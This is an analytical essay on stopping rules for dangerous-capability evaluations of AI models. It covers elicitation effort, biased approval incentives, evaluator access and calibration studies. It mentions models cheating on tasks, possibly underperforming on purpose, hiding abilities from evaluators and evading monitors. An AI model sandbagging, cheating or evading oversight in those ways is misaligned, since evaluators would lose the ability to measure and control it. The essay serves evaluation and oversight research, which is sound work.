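People often confuse optional stopping with motivated stopping. Optional stopping means using the results so far to decide when to stop. Motivated stopping means ending a search because the current answer is the one the searcher wants. Either can happen without the other. For example, an evaluator with nothing to gain may check the results every day and stop once they look clear, while a developer may follow a fixed schedule of three weak campaigns that it chose because they were unlikely to find anything.

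### Does it matter that the team looked?

Statisticians have argued about optional stopping for decades. Suppose two teams test the same model with the same method, and each records 299 failures followed by one success. Team A had planned to do 300 runs, while Team B had planned to continue until the first success.

A frequentist asks how often a plan would produce a result at least this extreme if some hypothesis were true, so the conclusion depends on the plan. Suppose the hypothesis is that the model succeeds in 1% of runs. Under Team A's plan, 300 runs would contain at most one success about 20% of the time, so Team A can't reject the hypothesis at the usual 5% level. Under Team B's plan, the first success would take at least 300 runs just under 5% of the time, so Team B can reject the hypothesis with the same data.

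The likelihood principle holds that the data bear on the success rate r only through their probability at each value of r. For both teams that probability is r(1 − r)²⁹⁹, so under this principle both have learned the same thing about r, and their plans are irrelevant. In 1954 Frank Anscombe examined whether researchers could analyse sequential observations as if they had fixed the sample size in advance. Jeffrey Rouder used simulations in *Optional Stopping: No Problem for Bayesians* (2014) to defend the Bayesian version of the view that stopping plans are irrelevant. When a simulated experiment ended with odds of ten to one for a hypothesis, the hypothesis was true about ten times as often as false, even if the experimenter had watched the odds to decide when to stop.

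Rianne de Heide and Peter Grünwald replied in *Why Optional Stopping Can Be a Problem for Bayesians* (2021) that whether optional stopping is safe depends on the prior. Rouder's simulations drew the truth from the same prior that the analyst used. Researchers usually rely on default priors chosen for convenience, and the guarantee can then fail. This matters for evaluators, who rarely have a prior they can defend in detail.

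The dispute matters less for a null result, though. If every run has failed, the probability of the data is (1 − r)ⁿ whether the team planned n runs or just stopped there, and both schools get roughly the same upper bound on r. Stopping early weakens the evidence, but anyone who knows n can calculate by how much. The dispute matters more when a team reruns a test until the score falls below a threshold, and the corrections for repeated looks apply in that case.

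### Effort is missing from the data

Under the likelihood principle, readers can disregard optional stopping only if they know everything the likelihood depends on. After a failed campaign, the likelihood depends on the detection probability q, which depends on how hard and how well the team searched. A report that a team ran one campaign and found nothing omits this information.

Suppose readers assume that q was 0.6, but it was 0.2 because the team used mediocre prompts and skipped fine-tuning. Readers think the failure to elicit the capability has lowered the chance that it exists from 10% to 4.3%, but the correct odds are 0.111 × 0.8 = 0.089, or a chance of 8.2%. In the earlier worked example, a developer should take precautions if the chance is above 4.8%, so this mistake changes the decision. Testing once and then releasing has an expected loss of 80, which is twice what readers believe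 and well above the 45 for taking precautions.

Readers also can't tell from the result how much effort the team made. Suppose they think it equally likely that q was 0.6 or 0.2. Because most models lack the capability, a team with the better campaign reports a null result 94% of the time, and a team with the weaker one 98% of the time. A null result therefore raises the chance that the campaign was the weaker one from 50% to only 51%.

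Readers who can't tell the two campaigns apart have to average over them, which gives a q of 0.4 and a 6.3% chance that the model has the capability. That is too high for release, even if the team ran the better campaign. Honest evaluators can therefore gain a lot by proving how hard they tried.

Better analysis afterwards can't make up for the missing effort. Kaur points out that rescoring, aggregating or reformatting the results can't make the evidence stronger than the testing procedure allowed.

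### Checking only the unwelcome answer

A team can lower its own detection probability without being lazy or dishonest. Peter Ditto and David Lopez showed a related effect in *Motivated Skepticism* (1992). Students used a paper strip that never changed colour to test their saliva for a fictitious enzyme deficiency. The researchers told some students that an unchanged strip meant they had the deficiency, and told others that it meant they did not. Students who got the bad news waited longer before deciding the test was finished, and more of them retested themselves.

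Like professional evaluators, these students had to decide when to accept a result. Suppose a team's model has just completed a dangerous task. The team has good reasons to check whether the model cheated, whether the grader made a mistake, and whether the model can do it again. If a true success passes each of these three checks with probability 0.7, perhaps because the model doesn't succeed every time, and the checks are independent, it passes all three with probability 0.7³, or about 34%.

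Suppose the campaign initially finds the capability 60% of the time when it is present. After the checks, each of which looked reasonable, the team reports it only 21% of the time. These rates are almost the same as the 0.6 and 0.2 in the earlier calculation.

The team should keep checking apparent successes, since false ones are common enough to justify this. It should choose the checks before seeing any results, scrutinize failures just as closely, and report any success that fails the checks, since an attacker can try many times.

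Motivated continuation is the opposite bias, in which someone who dislikes the current answer keeps asking for more evidence. A developer can show both biases by accepting a null result after a week but commissioning a six-month study when a test finds the capability. Stopping is suspicious when the developer likes the answer and hasn't run quick, inexpensive tests, such as rerunning the best scaffold with a larger token budget. Asking for more evidence is suspicious when the developer dislikes the answer and the proposed study would put off any need to act for months. Neither pattern proves a hidden motive, but an outsider can look for both. Anthropic avoided the second with Claude Opus 4 by applying stronger protections first and leaving the longer study for later.

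### An interested tester and an approver

*Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) presents an economic model of research paid for by a party that wants a particular answer. The model starts from Wald's sequential test and splits the statistician into two players. One, such as a drug company, pays for the research and decides when to stop. The other, such as a regulator, sees the results and decides whether to approve the product. The company gains the same amount from approval whether the product is good or bad, while the regulator gains from approving a good product and loses from approving a bad one.

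The two players are the developer and the approver. If the approver in the worked example had to decide immediately, it would approve whenever the chance that the model has the capability was below the break-even point of 4.8%.

Suppose the developer can apply for approval only once, and the approver must accept or refuse. Henry and Ottaviani show that the developer stops testing as soon as the approver would accept, because further research could only hurt its case. In the worked example, the chance that the model has the capability falls to 4.3% after one failed campaign, so the developer applies immediately. The best plan was to run up to three campaigns, which would have cut the expected loss due to a missed capability from 40 to 6.4.

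The approver can do even worse if research is free and the developer can add evidence in small amounts. Suppose that out of 1,000 models, 900 are harmless and 100 have the capability. The developer's ideal test clears all 900 harmless models and as many of the others as the approver will tolerate, which is 45, because 45 out of 945 is 4.8%. The test exposes the remaining 55. Each of the 45 dangerous releases causes a loss of 1,000, so the approver's expected loss is 45 per model, exactly what it would have been if the approver had put every model under precautions without testing. The developer gets all the benefit of the tests, even though every result it reports is true.

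The outcome changes with the approver's powers. Henry and Ottaviani connect three arrangements with stages in the history of American drug regulation:

| Arrangement | Period | When the approver says yes |
|---|---|---|
| The developer applies once, and the approver accepts or refuses | Early 20th century | As soon as approval is no worse than refusal |
| The approver can ask for more research | After a 1938 law | At a higher standard of evidence |
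| The approver commits to a standard before research begins | After a 1962 law | At a standard between the other two |

An approver that can ask for more research does so at the break-even point, where it loses nothing by waiting. But the developer pays for the research, and if the standard for approval is too high, it gives up sooner on products that look unpromising. An approver that commits to a standard in advance therefore sets it somewhat lower than it would case by case, so that the developer keeps testing for longer when early results are bad. Both sides are better off than when the approver decides case by case.

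Henry and Ottaviani find that whether approvers should have more power depends on the costs of research and delay. If research were free and delay harmless, an approver that committed to a standard would learn the whole truth and make no mistakes. With realistic costs, the ranking of who should decide largely reverses, and society may do better by leaving the decision to the developer, because approvers with strict standards ignore the developer's costs and benefits and keep good products off the market.

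This objection is probably weaker for dangerous capabilities. A drug company that gives up on approval can't sell the drug, but an AI developer that gives up on proving its model harmless can often release it with precautions. The developer may also care more about the truth than the company in the basic model does, since a disaster would bring lawsuits and damage its reputation.

Henry and Ottaviani assume that everyone sees the research results. They note that the outcome would be the same if the developer saw the results first and could disclose them verifiably, provided the approver could observe how long the research lasted. Those conditions aren't enough for elicitation. In their model, each day of research is equally informative, so the developer controls only when to stop. An elicitation team also controls how informative each day is, for example through the quality of its prompts,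 and the approver can't judge that from how long the testing lasted.

### Testing time

Developers usually decide how long outside evaluators have with a model before its release. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025. For Sonnet 4.5, AISI and Apollo Research each had less than a week. The European Union's Code of Practice considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations.

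With three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests, build a scaffold for the model or rerun tests that failed. Suppose evaluators have a 0.6 probability of detecting a capability within 20 business days, and the chance of finding it each day, if they haven't already, is constant. The probability of detecting it within five days is then 1 − 0.4^(1/4), or about 0.2. The real figure could be lower, because a team spends its first days getting its tools to work.

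None of this shows that a developer shortened the testing to avoid finding anything. As Charnock and colleagues note, longer testing takes up the developer's staff time and can delay a release, and the model may change so much in the meantime that the evaluators test the wrong version. Whatever the reason for the deadline, a week of testing supports a weaker conclusion than a month, so a report should state how many days the testing lasted.

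### A figure just below two

The clearest recent case of a finding that matched the evaluator's incentive is an estimate rather than the result of an elicitation campaign. The public version of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report put the acceleration below a factor of two, the threshold in the company's safety policy. METR agreed that the risk from the models of mid-July was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

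METR had read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and that the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

There is an innocent explanation for the public wording. Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, so "less than two" was its honest best guess. METR's estimate for October was about two, but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. Anthropic also gave METR the private version, without which nobody outside would have seen the difference. Still, the public wording left out the doubt about whether the company had crossed its threshold. Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's assessment that the company had already crossed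 it, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted text.

### Evaluators who benefit from alarm

Some evaluators have the opposite incentive. A research group that finds a frightening capability gets attention, and perhaps donations and influence. A security company can sell protection against it. Even a developer may like a reputation for building powerful models. It is hard to say how much these incentives affect results, and they don't prove bias any more than a developer's incentive to find nothing does.

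Alarming results are easier to check than null results, however. An evaluator who reports a success can share the transcript, and someone else can rerun the attempt. To check a null result, another team has to repeat the search. Checking offers less protection when the alarming claim is a forecast or an estimate, or when the evaluator reports one success without mentioning the 10,000 failures before it.

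Loose checking also makes an alarm less reliable. Suppose a campaign finds a real capability 60% of the time but reports a false success for 10% of models without it. If 10% of models have the capability, only 40% of the campaign's alarms are correct. Given the losses in the worked example, the developer should still take precautions after such an alarm, but it has good reason to have someone repeat the test.

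Evaluators can avoid one source of pressure by not taking payment from the developer. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no money from Anthropic for its assessment, though it accepted free tokens, which it mostly used to analyse data. An unpaid evaluator may still want to be invited back, which gives it a reason to avoid upsetting the developer.

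### Registering the stopping rule

A team can reduce its freedom to stop at a convenient moment by publishing its plan first. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose a protocol in which evaluators register their goals, design and project plan before testing. They can change the plan later if they document and justify the change. The protocol is partly a response to the incentives of commercial developers, who can choose flattering benchmarks, comparisons and methods of analysis. Carro and colleagues compare this to medicine, where companies often buried evidence that a drug was ineffective or had side effects, and where most countries have since required companies to register trials.

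For elicitation, the registered plan could name the methods, the minimum effort the team will spend on each, the checks it will apply to a success, and the condition for stopping. The team would then have to explain in public why it stopped early or added a check that wasn't in the plan. Extra campaigns would also change the plan, but they are easy to justify.

Registration deals well with optional stopping and selective reporting but does little about weak effort, because a developer can register a weak plan and follow it exactly. Someone other than the developer therefore needs to judge the plan before testing starts, which is also when an approver in Henry and Ottaviani's model would commit to a standard.

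### Making the effort visible

An effort log records the hours, tokens and configurations that a team used, and ideally who did the work. It shows how long the research lasted, which Henry and Ottaviani's approver needs to see, and would reveal a campaign that ended after two days. But a team can easily pad the log, and it shows little about the quality of the work.

With a positive control, readers can use the log to estimate q. Suppose a team spends 20 days on each of ten models known to have a capability and finds it in six. If the team then logs 20 days of similar work on a new model, readers have some basis for assuming a detection probability of about 0.6. If it logs only five days, they should assume a much lower probability.

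Transcripts show more about the quality of testing than a log does. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using AI to review GPT-5's reasoning during tests. The review caught many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether the results could be misleading. Such answers are useful, but they require trusting the developer.

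Reading transcripts is a good way to find broken tools, refusals and false successes. If a developer shares all its own testers' transcripts, outsiders can also judge whether poor performance reflects the model's limits or inadequate testing. But the transcripts cannot show how the model would have responded to a method that nobody tried. They may also contain dangerous information, so Charnock and colleagues suggest redacting details that don't affect the main results, or sharing the transcripts only with evaluators who have strong security.

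### What outside sign-off adds

An outside reviewer with no stake in the release can correct a biased judgement about when the evidence is sufficient. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report and objected that its argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR published two versions of the review, one of the report as it stood and one that took account of the changes it expected Anthropic to make.

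The value of a sign-off depends on what the reviewer can see and publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But a reader who sees only published reviews can't know whether a company with veto power has ever blocked one.

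METR had far more access for its November assessment. Its staff worked for 11 weeks, held about 15 interviews and saw internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made the redactions described earlier, and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. This at least told readers what they were missing, but they still had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", a phrase Brinsa quotes.

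METR neither asked for nor received access to test the unreleased models itself, so even this assessment was not a second attempt at elicitation. Like Henry and Ottaviani's weakest approver, a reviewer who can only read the developer's evidence has to accept or refuse what the developer chose to collect. To correct motivated stopping, the reviewer also needs the power to order another campaign, enough time to run it, and the right to publish what it finds.

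## Why is there no accepted stopping rule?

Even a reviewer with plenty of time, full access and no stake in the answer would have no agreed standard for how long to keep searching for a capability. Some of the reasons are practical and could be removed with money or better record-keeping, but others would remain however well evaluators did their work.

### Nobody can list the methods still to come

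To judge how likely an untried method is to succeed, a team needs some idea of what the untried methods are. It can list the known ones, but ten techniques, each switched on or off, already give 1,023 combinations with at least one on, before anyone chooses settings. The team can try a sample of these, and outsiders can check whether it left out anything promising.

This doesn't work for techniques that don't exist yet. We could instead count how often new techniques have brought large gains and assume that the rate will continue, but people can reasonably disagree about which years and techniques to count. Davidson, Denain and colleagues point out in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) that techniques often start to work only when models are large enough, so a technique's failure on older models is weak evidence about whether it will work on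 a new model.

The disagreement can be large enough to change the decision. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having some dangerous capability. One evaluator thinks that, if the model has it, there is a 5% chance that only a technique nobody has invented could reveal it. Another puts this chance at 40%, and neither has data that would persuade the other. By the formula for shared blind spots, failed campaigns can never bring the chance of a missed capability below 0.6% with the first estimate, or 4.3% with the second.

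The problem may shrink if future models depend less on scaffolds. Barnett and Thiergart suggest this could happen because developers will train models directly for long tasks with tools, though they call this very uncertain. Even if they are right, evaluators would still have no agreed probability to put into a stopping rule.

### Models improve after the tests end

Davidson and colleagues reviewed ways to improve a model after training and expressed the benefit of each as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement. If a model with a search tool performs as well as a similar model with no tool but five times the training compute, the tool's gain is 5.

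| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks |
| Putting a few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one language benchmark, less on others |
| An agent scaffold called LATS | Over 10 on a coding benchmark |
| Having a second model pick the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | Over 67 in mathematics, about 5 in science and engineering |
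| The same fine-tuning, then taking the most common of several answers | Over 2,000 in mathematics, over 6 in science and engineering |

Most of the techniques had gains above 5. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the original training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01%. GPT-4's training compute cost an estimated $50 million, so those shares come to $500,000 and $5,000, not counting labour. Many more people can afford that than can afford to train a frontier model.

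These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues worked from other researchers' published results, could often calculate only a minimum, and warn that a gain on one benchmark may not carry over to others. The figures are also dated, because developers have since built some of the techniques, including step-by-step reasoning, into their models. Applying those techniques again brings no further gain.

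More recent evidence is less clear. McFadyen and colleagues' gains from larger token budgets show how much capability a test with a small budget can miss, but they came from a single experiment, not from later tests of a model that had already been cleared. Claude Mythos Preview failed the Cooling Tower attack in April 2026, but the checkpoint that later completed it was newer. Clearer evidence would require someone to retest an unchanged model with new methods, and evaluators have little reason to do that once a better model is out.

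A model can change between testing and release. OpenAI (2024) gave a near-final version of its o1-preview model 12 attempts at each of a set of hacking challenges, and it solved 26.7% of the high-school-level challenges and 2.5% of the professional-level ones. The final version solved 43.0% and 7.3%. OpenAI judged that neither version reached its threshold for medium risk, but a team that tested only the earlier version would have reported success rates that were too low for the released model.

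Davidson and colleagues recommend a safety buffer. This would deal with part of the problem, but its size is hard to choose. A buffer of six times the training compute would cover a gain of 5 but not one of 26 or 2,000. Developers can also repeat the search at intervals and whenever an important technique appears, but they then need a rule for stopping each new search and for how long a null result remains valid.

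### Which ceiling?

Evaluators who agree on all the evidence may still stop testing at different times because they want to know different things. Suppose a model's best score on a hacking test is 40%, and they would consider 60% dangerous.

When to stop depends on what the evaluator wants to know. An evaluator who asks what a particular criminal group could achieve may stop with the current results if the group has less money and skill than the evaluators. Someone who asks what anyone could achieve within a year has to allow for new techniques. If similar models usually gained 10 points in the year after release but some gained 25, that evaluator should keep searching or recommend precautions. An evaluator who wants to find the model's true ceiling has no natural place to stop.

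Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that how much capability evaluators need to elicit depends on the threat. For misuse, evaluators need to elicit at least as much as attackers could. They may do so if they can fine-tune the model and use a version without safety training, while the public gets only monitored access. They lose much of that advantage if someone steals the model's weights or the developer publishes them. For a model that might cause harm on its own, evaluators need to get close to its "true limit", and Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way for evaluators to show that they have done so.

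Official guidance can combine these aims. The European Union's 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI) requires developers to at least match the elicitation abilities of the relevant attackers. Their elicitation must also match how they expect people to use the model, including scaffolds and tools that the developers plan to add or that users already have for similar models. An evaluator could meet these minimum requirements. But developers must also "minimise the risk of under-elicitation", and one more campaign would nearly always reduce that risk a little.

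Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares this requirement with what eight developers had published about their own elicitation. One entry records flexible token limits in cyber tests and results from five attempts per question in tests on weapons. Such entries are useful for comparing developers, but a list of techniques doesn't show whether the team used them for long enough.

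This obstacle is the easiest to reduce. A report can state whose ability to elicit the capability it estimates, over what period and with what resources, and readers can then judge the report against that target. Stating the target doesn't help with a model that might act on its own, because the true limit of its capability matters in that case.

### Six days with o1-preview

In 2024 METR had to stop testing OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini before it was satisfied. According to OpenAI's system card for o1, METR received an early version of o1-preview on August 26, o1-mini on August 28 and o1-preview itself on September 3. Its testing ended on September 9.

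With a simple scaffold, o1-preview did worse than models already public. It was good at planning and writing code in one step, but struggled to use tools and respond to feedback. METR then adapted the scaffold, for example by having the agent choose among several options at each step. With these changes, the agent did about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model in METR's tests, and made some progress on two of seven difficult AI research tasks.

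METR concluded that it could not confidently put an upper bound on what o1-preview could do, although a team that looked only at the final score could have reported that it was no more capable than a model already on the market. The model reasoned and planned well, and a little work on the scaffold had raised its score substantially. Many of the remaining failures looked fixable, and METR thought only a small proportion reflected fundamental limits. These signs suggested that more work would bring further gains, but METR had run out of time.

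By 2026 METR had somewhat more time and much better information. It had 10 business days with Claude Mythos 5.1 and could see the model's reasoning (METR, 2026). Anthropic also supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and made an employee available for an interview, and METR relied mainly on this information rather than on its own tests. METR again had 10 business days with Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026), half of what the EU's Code considers appropriate for most evaluations. Earlier in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all given METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

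Other evaluators have had less time. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists AISI as having three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of that model because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long. An AI model compiled the list and miclchen spot-checked it, so individual entries may be wrong.

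More time would not have been enough to set an upper bound on capability in some of METR's recent evaluations. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and again could not set one. METR had seen failures in o1-preview that it might have been able to fix, but it needed harder tasks to find the limits of Mythos 5, which solved some tasks that no public model in METR's earlier tests had solved. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

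Cheating makes measurement harder still. METR often reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) calculated three very different values:

| Treatment of runs in which the model cheated | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
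| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. Based on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, it still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research. That judgement seems reasonable, but it depended little on a rule for ending elicitation.

Developers could solve much of the access problem by giving evaluators a month instead of two weeks. The EU's Code also calls for enough computation for long runs and repeats, and engineering help to fix bugs and refusals that lower scores. Even with better access, someone would still have to write harder tasks. Very good access can also leave a lot of doubt. In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR found that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers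 at both organisations remained quite uncertain about it.

### Can testing show that a model is unable?

Barnett and Thiergart think that behavioural tests, however thorough, can never set an upper bound on what a model can do.

One of their arguments is that a model may learn during a task. It may narrowly fail at every component of an attack when evaluators test the components separately, but still complete the whole attack if it can pick up the missing skills from documents or its own mistakes as it works. Another is that evaluators can fine-tune a model on examples of known software flaws, but have no examples of a kind of flaw that no person has discovered. Evaluators also can't test for a threat they haven't thought of.

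If these arguments are right, the case for releasing a model should rest mainly on something other than inability. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, from around the start of 2025, reports that some researchers expected this change. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research predicted that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". Lawrence Chan of METR said developers would then have to argue that a model couldn't do harm while closely monitored. Evaluators would test this by assuming the model wants to cause harm and having a red team look for ways past the safeguards.

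The prediction was partly right, as inability arguments have failed for some capabilities but still hold, with less confidence, for others. By May 2025 Anthropic could no longer clearly rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed stronger protections against misuse for weapons. But more than a year later, METR still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

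Relying on safeguards does not remove the stopping problem, because a red team that fails to defeat a safeguard also has to decide when to stop trying. Its failure, like a failure to elicit a capability, depends on the team's skill and imagination. Safeguards do have two advantages, since a developer can repair a weak one and monitoring can continue to find problems after release.

Inability and safeguards can also support each other. If there is a 5% chance that testing missed a capability, and a 10% chance that the safeguards would fail to contain it, the combined risk is 0.5%. But the 10% has to apply to models whose capability went undetected. It would be too low if a model that can deliberately hide an ability from evaluators is also unusually good at evading monitors, which may be the case.

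The main reply to the sceptics is that developers have to make decisions, and a null result can help them even if it proves nothing. A failed search is strong evidence of inability if it was very likely to detect the capability had it been present, so Barnett and Thiergart go too far when they say that it provides no strong evidence. The strength of the evidence then depends on how well evaluators can justify that detection probability.

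Their own proposal in *Declare and Justify* addresses this. Regulators would require developers to publish the assumptions behind an evaluation and justify them, and outside experts would review the justifications. For an existing model there are three main assumptions:

- The evaluators have considered every relevant way the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the dangerous task.
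- The evaluators have drawn out enough of the model's ability.

The last of these is too vague to check, but a team can break it into specific claims. It might state that no known scaffold would raise the score by more than 10 points, that the score has stopped rising with the token budget, and that the attackers in question would spend less than $1 million. A second team can test the scaffolds, anyone with the data can check whether the score has stopped rising, and security experts can dispute the attackers' budget. However, the only way to check a claim that nobody will invent a better method this year is to wait.

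The proposal's weak point is its response to a failed justification. Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators halt development in high-risk cases unless the assumptions hold with very high probability, but they also say that many of the assumptions cannot currently be well justified. In practice, that would halt most high-risk development. Some people would welcome this, but a regulator could adopt the list of assumptions and require precautions instead of a halt.

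### Scoring the decision to stop

An evaluation team that stops searching for a capability seldom learns what it missed, so it gets little feedback on its decision to stop. Barnett and Thiergart noted in 2024 that evaluators had no track record of forecasting what future models could do, and might have few generations of models in which to build one. Judgements about when to stop have the same problem. Anthropic's estimates of what three more months of elicitation would find in Claude 3 Opus were specific enough to score, but to score them, someone would have had to spend those months testing an ageing model.

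Older publications often describe their tests too vaguely for anyone to repeat them. *Frontier Lag* found that only 18.4% of the academic papers available in full gave the evaluation date. Of those on reasoning models, which can work through a problem before answering, 21.2% disclosed whether reasoning was turned on.

A calibration study would supply the missing record. It could work like this:

1. When a team stops, it saves the exact version of the model, the tasks, the scaffold, the settings and the best score.
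2. The team forecasts the chance that someone will show the capability in that version within three months, and within a year. It also forecasts how much the best score will rise.
3. On each of those dates, a new team searches again, with the best methods then available and a budget fixed in advance.
4. The organisers compare the results with the forecasts.

The Brier score is a common way to score such forecasts. It is the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower is better. Suppose after 20 null results, later teams find the capability in four of the models.

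| Forecasts at the moment of stopping | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 5% for every model | 0.183 |
| 20% for every model | 0.160 |
| 5% for the 16 models where nothing turned up, 60% for the other four | 0.034 |

A team that forecast 20% every time had the right average but could not tell which searches had stopped too soon. The forecasts in the last row are much more useful, because a developer could have continued testing only those four models.

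The study would have to be large. If teams always forecast 5% and are right, four or more discoveries among 20 models would happen less than 2% of the time, so that result would be good evidence of overconfidence. But if the true rate were 15%, 20 models would yield that many discoveries only about 35% of the time. With 100 models and a threshold of ten discoveries, the study would detect this overconfidence about 94% of the time. These figures assume that the discoveries are independent, but one new scaffold could lead to 30 discoveries in the same month, so the organisers should spread the study over several years.

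Researchers could use the same data to compare stopping rules. They could find from each campaign's log when a patience rule, METR's rule about types of failure or a fixed limit of 20 days would have ended the campaign. They could then add up the effort each rule would have saved and the capabilities it would have missed.

A calibration study would measure what people can get a model to do within a year, not the most it can do, since the later team may fail for the same reasons as the earlier one. It therefore wouldn't address the concern about models that hide their abilities. Developers would also have to keep old models available and protect forecasters from pressure to give low estimates.

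Researchers could start with models whose weights are public, because no developer can withdraw them. They could use harmless tasks of similar difficulty instead of dangerous ones. They could also rerun the original tests, with current scaffolds, on models from 2024 and 2025 whose evaluators kept good records. Most of those evaluators made no forecasts that could be scored, but the gains would show how much capability a typical round of elicitation missed.
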